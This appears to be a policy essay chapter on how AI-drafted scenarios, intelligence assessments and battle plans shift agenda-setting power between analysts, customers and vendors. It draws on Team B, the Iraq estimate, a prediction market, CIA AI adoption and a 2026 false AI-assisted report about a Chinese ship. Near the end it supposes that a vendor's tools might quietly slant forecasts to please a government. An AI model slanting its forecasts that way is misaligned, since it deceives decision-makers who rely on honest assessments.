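A team that lists ten uncertainties can choose 45 pairs of them as axes. Each pair gives four scenarios, for a total of 180, and an AI tool could draft all of them in an afternoon. No minister will read 180 scenarios, so somebody has to pick four. Fast drafting therefore leaves most of the power with the person who makes the selection, and the selection is easy to present as a summary.

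The axes have the largest effect on the agenda. If Chicago's department builds its scenarios around the size of the road charge and the price of petrol, more frequent buses cannot appear in any of the four scenarios. Asking for more scenarios on the same axes won't help. The alderman needs to choose at least one axis herself, which takes one sentence in a prompt, and then compare her four scenarios with the department's.

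The number of scenarios also matters. Taylor cites the economist Charles Goodhart, a former member of the Bank's committee, who warned that people tend to assume the middle of an odd number of scenarios is the central one. Someone writing three scenarios can therefore make a favourite look moderate by placing a more extreme one on each side, much as the middle camera attracted buyers. An even number removes the obvious middle. Rough probabilities, which Taylor also favours, would help more, because readers could then see that an extreme scenario was a one-in-twenty case, like the energy prices in Scenario C.

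Omissions are the hardest to notice. Sarma and colleagues advise planners to look for futures that are plausible, serious and poorly prepared for, and not to plan only for comfortable ones. Taylor praises the European Central Bank for keeping a library of scenarios under continuous review, so that staff don't have to invent them in a hurry. A government could publish such a library, including scenarios it had considered and dropped, and let outsiders add to it. Officials would still choose which scenarios the minister saw, but an opposition party, a union or a bus passengers' group could point to the ones left out.

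## Who holds the power in intelligence analysis, the forecaster or the customer

Because the Bank of England published its assumptions, Alan Taylor could show which scenarios it had left out. Intelligence agencies keep most of their forecasts secret, so usually only the analysts and their "customers" (the agencies' term for the presidents, ministers and generals who read their work) can notice a missing option. If politics sets the agenda, customers will get the forecasts they want and ignore the others. If forecasts set it, analysts should be able to change which options customers consider. Most of the evidence is about human analysts, and some of it is fifty years old, so it is a better guide to how customers treat forecasters than to what an AI tool would change.

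### Who asks the questions

Customers depend on analysts because they can't sit in on a foreign government's meetings or inspect its missile sites. *AI and Expertise*, by an American counterintelligence analyst writing as Martin, calls intelligence a delegation of decision-makers' senses and sense-making. This dependence gives analysts some of what Aghion and Tirole call real authority, but governments decide what to delegate. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) describes a British process in which the government first sets requirements for information, the agencies collect it, assessment staff weigh it, and the finished reports go to decision-makers.

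The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, sets the rules for American analysts in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015). The directive forbids analysts to shape an assessment to suit a policy or an audience, and directs them to write about what matters to their customers and not to avoid difficult judgements. Analysts may therefore raise questions that nobody asked, but they have little incentive to raise ones their customers would rather avoid.

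Analysts must also state how likely an event is, using one of seven bands. "Very unlikely" means 5 to 20%, and "unlikely" means 20 to 45%. Intercept's 7% and a forecast of 10% would both be "very unlikely", so a vendor who slanted a forecast by three points would usually not change what the customer reads. But moving a forecast from 21% to 19% would change "unlikely" to "very unlikely".

The directive also requires analysts to assess plausible alternatives, especially when the evidence is uncertain or an unlikely event would have serious consequences. According to the National Intelligence University, the rules stem from a 2004 law that Congress passed after the September 11 attacks and a faulty estimate of Iraq's weapons. Agencies have struggled to apply them consistently because the directive does not define levels of confidence. The UK government's *Explaining uncertainty in UK intelligence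 assessment* sets out a similar probability scale and a separate rating for analysts' confidence.

### A rival team with one point of view

In 1975 President Gerald Ford's board of outside intelligence advisers complained that the CIA was underestimating Soviet nuclear forces. The complaint had some basis, because in the 1960s the CIA had forecast fewer missiles than the Soviet Union went on to build. The board wanted outsiders to write a competing estimate from the same secret evidence. The CIA's director, William Colby, resisted, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed in 1976.

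Three outside panels took part, and the one on Soviet aims became famous as Team B. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian known for his hard line on the Soviet Union, chaired it. The panel accused the CIA of counting weapons while neglecting what Soviet leaders meant to do with them, and of assuming that those leaders thought like Americans. It concluded that Moscow wanted to be able to fight and win a nuclear war.

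The customer's side chose both the question, whether the CIA had been too relaxed, and the kind of people who would answer it. Nobody set up a panel of experts who thought the CIA was too alarmed. The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded in 1978 that Team B represented only one segment of opinion. Raymond Garthoff, a former CIA analyst and diplomat, later compared the panel's report with what had happened and found that nearly all its criticisms of the CIA were wrong and exaggerated the danger. For instance, Team B expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the actual number was less than half that.

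A 1989 CIA review found that the agency had also been wrong, repeatedly overestimating from 1974 to 1986 how fast the Soviet Union would modernise its nuclear forces. Nobody appointed a panel to argue for slower modernisation, but on that question such a panel would probably have been more accurate than either the CIA or the panel that was appointed.

The story reached the press within weeks. Several members of Team B later took posts under Ronald Reagan, who greatly increased military spending. But they would have held the same views without the exercise, so it is hard to say how much difference their report made.

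For a few dollars, anyone can now repeat the Team B exercise of 1976, in which outside experts challenged the CIA's estimates of Soviet strength. A minister who dislikes an official forecast can ask an AI tool for signs that the forecast understates the threat, then present the answer as an independent second opinion.

### An estimate that came after the argument

In August 2002 the US vice-president, Dick Cheney, said there was no doubt Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. The White House had not asked for a national intelligence estimate, the intelligence agencies' joint judgement, to support the claim. Democrats on the Senate Intelligence Committee asked for one in September, and the agencies finished it in about three weeks, shortly before Congress voted to authorise war. The agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme.

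The estimate gave little weight to the possibility that Iraq had destroyed its weapons and was hiding the fact. It did record that the State Department's intelligence bureau doubted Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme, and that the Energy Department's experts thought some aluminium tubes were for ordinary rockets, not for enriching uranium as the CIA believed. But the public version, released days later, dropped many of the caveats and did not name the agencies that disagreed.

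American inspectors later found that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991. In 2004 the Senate committee concluded that the evidence did not support most of the estimate's main judgements. The following year a presidential commission called the agencies "dead wrong". Neither inquiry found that officials had pressured analysts into changing their conclusions, although the commission thought the atmosphere had discouraged scepticism.

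In this case, the view that politics sets the agenda fits the president better than Congress. The administration was arguing for war before the estimate existed, and then used the estimate much as Boswell's ministers used experts. Many members of Congress had no source other than the estimate. Like the voter told that a "no" will leave the schools with nothing, they had to judge what would happen if they refused, and the forecast made refusal look dangerous.

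The customer also left out the question of what would follow an invasion of Iraq. Paul Pillar, who oversaw estimates on the Middle East, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* in 2006 that no policymaker in the administration asked him for an assessment of this until a year into the war. His team had already written one in January 2003, warning that rival groups in Iraq might well fight one another unless an occupying force prevented it. But the analysts could not make the president's advisers discuss the subject.

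### Better forecasts that few people used

American agencies also tried to improve the forecasts themselves. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the agencies, ran a public forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015. The Good Judgment Project won it by training forecasters, putting them in teams and giving more weight to its superforecasters.

From 2010 IARPA and ODNI also ran a prediction market on the agencies' classified network, where traders used points instead of money. About 4,300 people made an estimated 190,000 forecasts, which were more accurate than traditional intelligence reports, according to *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022). Yet one person interviewed for the paper estimated that analysts had cited the market in only 10 to 20 finished reports. No agency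 would take permanent responsibility for the market, and its funding ran out in 2020.

Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 people who had produced or used intelligence, from regional analysts to a national security adviser. They asked how a new forecasting programme could become permanent, and sorted the answers by the obstacle each one implied.

| Obstacle | Share of interviewees |
|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics, such as analysts having no career reason to use the forecasts | 60% |
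| Decision-makers' lack of interest in probabilities | 56% |
| Not knowing how accurate the forecasts were | 48% |
| Difficulty of use | 8% |
| Not being able to see how the forecasts worked | 8% |

The market gave a junior analyst's forecast the same standing as a senior one's, which threatened people who had built careers on their expertise. It also created a record of who had been wrong. One former user thought that most big decisions don't depend on whether the chance of an event is 20% or 40%. Another thought the designers had tried to make analysis "more accurate rather than more useful".

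These are the views of a small group, many of whom the researchers knew through earlier forecasting projects, and people may be wrong about why something failed. Still, the result fits the politics view, because the agencies had better forecasts and mostly ignored them, and the customers didn't insist on them.

An AI tool removes some of these obstacles. It gives reasons, which one interviewee thought customers needed to make sense of a probability, and an official can ask it about the decision in front of her instead of waiting for somebody to list the question. But the most important difference may be political support. AI has several powerful champions, while the prediction market never had the one that many interviewees thought a forecasting system needed.

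### A report that looked official

DiMolfetta (2026), in *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI*, quotes John Ratcliffe, the CIA's director, as saying that the agency cannot wait for a risk-free approach. In April 2026 his deputy, Michael Ellis, announced that the CIA had run more than 300 AI projects the previous year and had generated an intelligence report with AI for the first time. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) describes Ellis's plan for AI assistants that help analysts draft key judgements, edit their prose and compare drafts with the agency's standards.

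Ellis promised that the assistants wouldn't do analysts' thinking for them. But key judgements are the part of a report a busy customer is most likely to read, so an assistant that drafts them has some influence over presentation, the last of the five points of control. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) goes further than Ellis's reported words and describes the first AI report as written without human involvement. Neither account identifies the report's subject or readers.

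Two British intelligence bodies, the Joint Intelligence Organisation and GCHQ, commissioned a study of how to tell decision-makers that AI had contributed to an assessment. Hughes and her co-authors conducted the study for the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at the Alan Turing Institute. Over seven months in 2023 and 2024, they interviewed people across the British government, held focus groups, and ran a simulated scenario with senior officials.

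The decision-makers varied greatly in how well they understood AI. They generally trusted it more to identify events than to work out causes, and trusted it more when other kinds of intelligence supported it. This suggests they would be wary of a tool's forecasts of what each policy would do, which most directly shape a list of options. Hughes and colleagues recommended plain language in the report itself, technical details on request, optional expert briefings before high-stakes decisions, and formal accreditation of AI systems. They also wanted guidance on when a report should mention AI. The study predates today's best forecasting tools, and it concentrated on how agencies assess and present intelligence, so it offers little evidence on who sets the requirements.

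In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, American officers received an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The report was false and didn't disclose its use of AI, and it nearly caused a military confrontation. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), which summarises their reporting, an analyst at Special Operations Command had put information about the ship's cargo into a chatbot, which combined public sources with secret intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, and circulated it.

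Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were already in the air before anyone checked the report closely. CNN relied on anonymous sources and couldn't establish what the ship was really carrying. Ynet credits officials who took a second look with discovering the mistake, while The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits an analyst.

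A chatbot's mistake put the boarding of a Chinese ship on the agenda, though nobody appears to have steered its answer and no customer had asked for it. That is hard to explain if politics alone sets the agenda. The mistake was one of identification, the task on which the British officials trusted AI most. Directive 203 tells analysts to describe their sources and methods, and a line disclosing the chatbot's use might have prompted an earlier check. Instead, the standard format gave officers a reason to trust a report that nobody had verified.

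### Three hundred plans for one problem

Military staffs also write options, normally giving a commander a few possible plans, called courses of action, to choose from. In 2025 the US Air Force ran a series of trials, known as DASH, in which companies' AI tools competed with human planners on simulated problems.

Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) gives the speeds in the second trial. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* gives the Air Force's own results for the third trial, which included British and Canadian personnel.

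| Trial | Human planners | AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds |
| Third | About 19 minutes; 48% of plans viable | Under a minute; 97% of the best tool's plans viable |

The Pentagon rated the tools in the second trial as accurate as people, although only 70% of one tool's recommendations were valid. A general on the team told reporters that not all the AI plans would have worked. The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather, and subtle errors are harder for a hurried officer to spot.

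In the third trial, the human planners faced problems outside their training, under time pressure and with unfamiliar data. The company behind the best tool had reformatted the whole briefing package for its software in advance. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) reports that none of the six companies' tools was ready for real operations, and that the Air Force did not name the companies. The 97% figure is also the best result among several tools, so a typical tool probably did worse. The Air Force has continued its experiments, and *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) again reports faster decisions.

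Two companies in the second trial each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. An officer who spent one minute on each solution would need five hours to review one problem. If 30% were invalid, as with the weaker tool, 90 of the 300 would be unusable. As with the 180 scenarios, most of the power goes to the person or program that picks the three or four solutions the commander sees.

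The commander still has a good deal of control, because the tools look for ways to carry out her stated intent. If she had asked for plans to intercept the Chinese ship, she could have received 300 valid ones, none of which would have included checking the cargo again. The trials measured whether each plan would work, but not whether the set left out a better option.

### One supplier from search to forecast

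Suppose a president's adviser wants to know whether a country will test a missile this year. An analyst might search with one company's software, read secret reports, argue with colleagues and then write a judgement. If a single vendor supplied the search, the summary and the forecast, it would influence three of the five points of control: selecting the evidence, running the models and presenting the result. The adviser would still choose the question and could define what counts as a test.

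A mistake in the search would also affect everything after it. Suppose the search misses a crucial document 20% of the time. When it does, neither the summary nor the forecast can use that document, so all three will agree and still be wrong. A second search with independent mistakes would cut the chance of missing the document to 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. Rival models tend to make similar mistakes, so the real figure would probably be higher.

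Customers may also stop asking analysts. Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, warns in *Software-Defined Intelligence* that intelligence agencies could become obsolete before they realise it. The Jerusalem Post reports that the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 aims to give leading AI models to three million military and civilian staff, at every classification level. A general with such a model can get an answer in seconds and reword the question until she likes the result, with no analyst to object.

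This would weaken analysts but not necessarily the vendor, whose choices about sources and instructions would reach the general directly. It could also strengthen the customer, because analysts are often the ones who tell her she has asked the wrong question. Pillar's team wrote about the aftermath of the Iraq war without being asked by the president's advisers. An AI tool could do the same only if somebody had set it up to produce such warnings unprompted.

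American customers already have ways to discipline analysts. The CIA (2026) announced that in February 2026 Ratcliffe had ordered 19 of its reports from the previous decade retracted or substantially revised because they were not independent of politics. The President's Intelligence Advisory Board, the successor to the board that had pressed for Team B, had identified the reports, and an internal review agreed. The released examples covered subjects such as contraceptive shortages and LGBT activists. Whatever the reports' quality, the order could discourage analysts from choosing similar subjects. In *What They Want to Hear*, Curlee (2026) argues that firings and withdrawn security clearances have taught analysts to keep quiet.

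A vendor can lose a contract, though it need not fear losing a security clearance. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to relax its restrictions on domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The defense secretary labelled its products a supply-chain risk, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to phase them out, which the company challenged in court. Ellis later said, without naming Anthropic, that the CIA "cannot allow the whims of a single company" to limit its use of AI. In August a Pentagon official told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the military had kept its access to the most advanced AI and had recently added a new version of Google's Gemini within four days of its release.

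The dispute was over how the military could use the models, not over a forecast. But it shows that a government can replace a vendor whose terms it dislikes, so a vendor has little power to openly refuse its demands. Quietly slanting a few forecasts would be safer for the vendor, and the threat of replacement may encourage it to please the customer, as competition encouraged credit-rating agencies to please theirs.

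The dissents over Iraq came from agencies with their own experts and evidence, such as the Energy Department, which knew a great deal about uranium centrifuges. If every agency drafted its judgements with the same few models, such disagreements might disappear before they reached a footnote. American officials say different parts of the government now use different tools under different rules, according to The Jerusalem Post. This makes AI use harder to supervise, but it may also preserve some independence.

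### What outsiders can't check

Almost all the evidence that would show how much power AI tools have in intelligence is secret. No agency has published how many of its assessments AI helped to write, how accurate they were, or how often customers question an AI tool directly. CNN couldn't determine whether the chatbot that misread the cargo was a commercial product or a government one. The false report became public only because people talked to reporters, so there is no way to tell whether it was a rare accident.

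The alderman in Chicago can rerun a forecast because she has the same sources as the transport department, but a journalist who doubts a secret estimate has neither the documents behind it nor the question it answers. Checking the estimate depends on insiders, such as the congressional intelligence committees and the ombuds who hears analysts' complaints about bias. Directive 203 gives these insiders a standard for judging analysts but does not mention AI. A separate directive, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence*, refers questions of analytic bias back to Directive 203.

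The interviews about the prediction market suggest one check that would work even when the analysis stays secret. Sixty percent of interviewees would have required analysts to mention the market's forecast and explain any disagreement with it, though others feared that analysts would treat this as box-ticking. With an AI tool, the analyst would have to write down her own probability before seeing the tool's. A customer who then read "analysts 40%, tool 15%" would know to ask why they differed.
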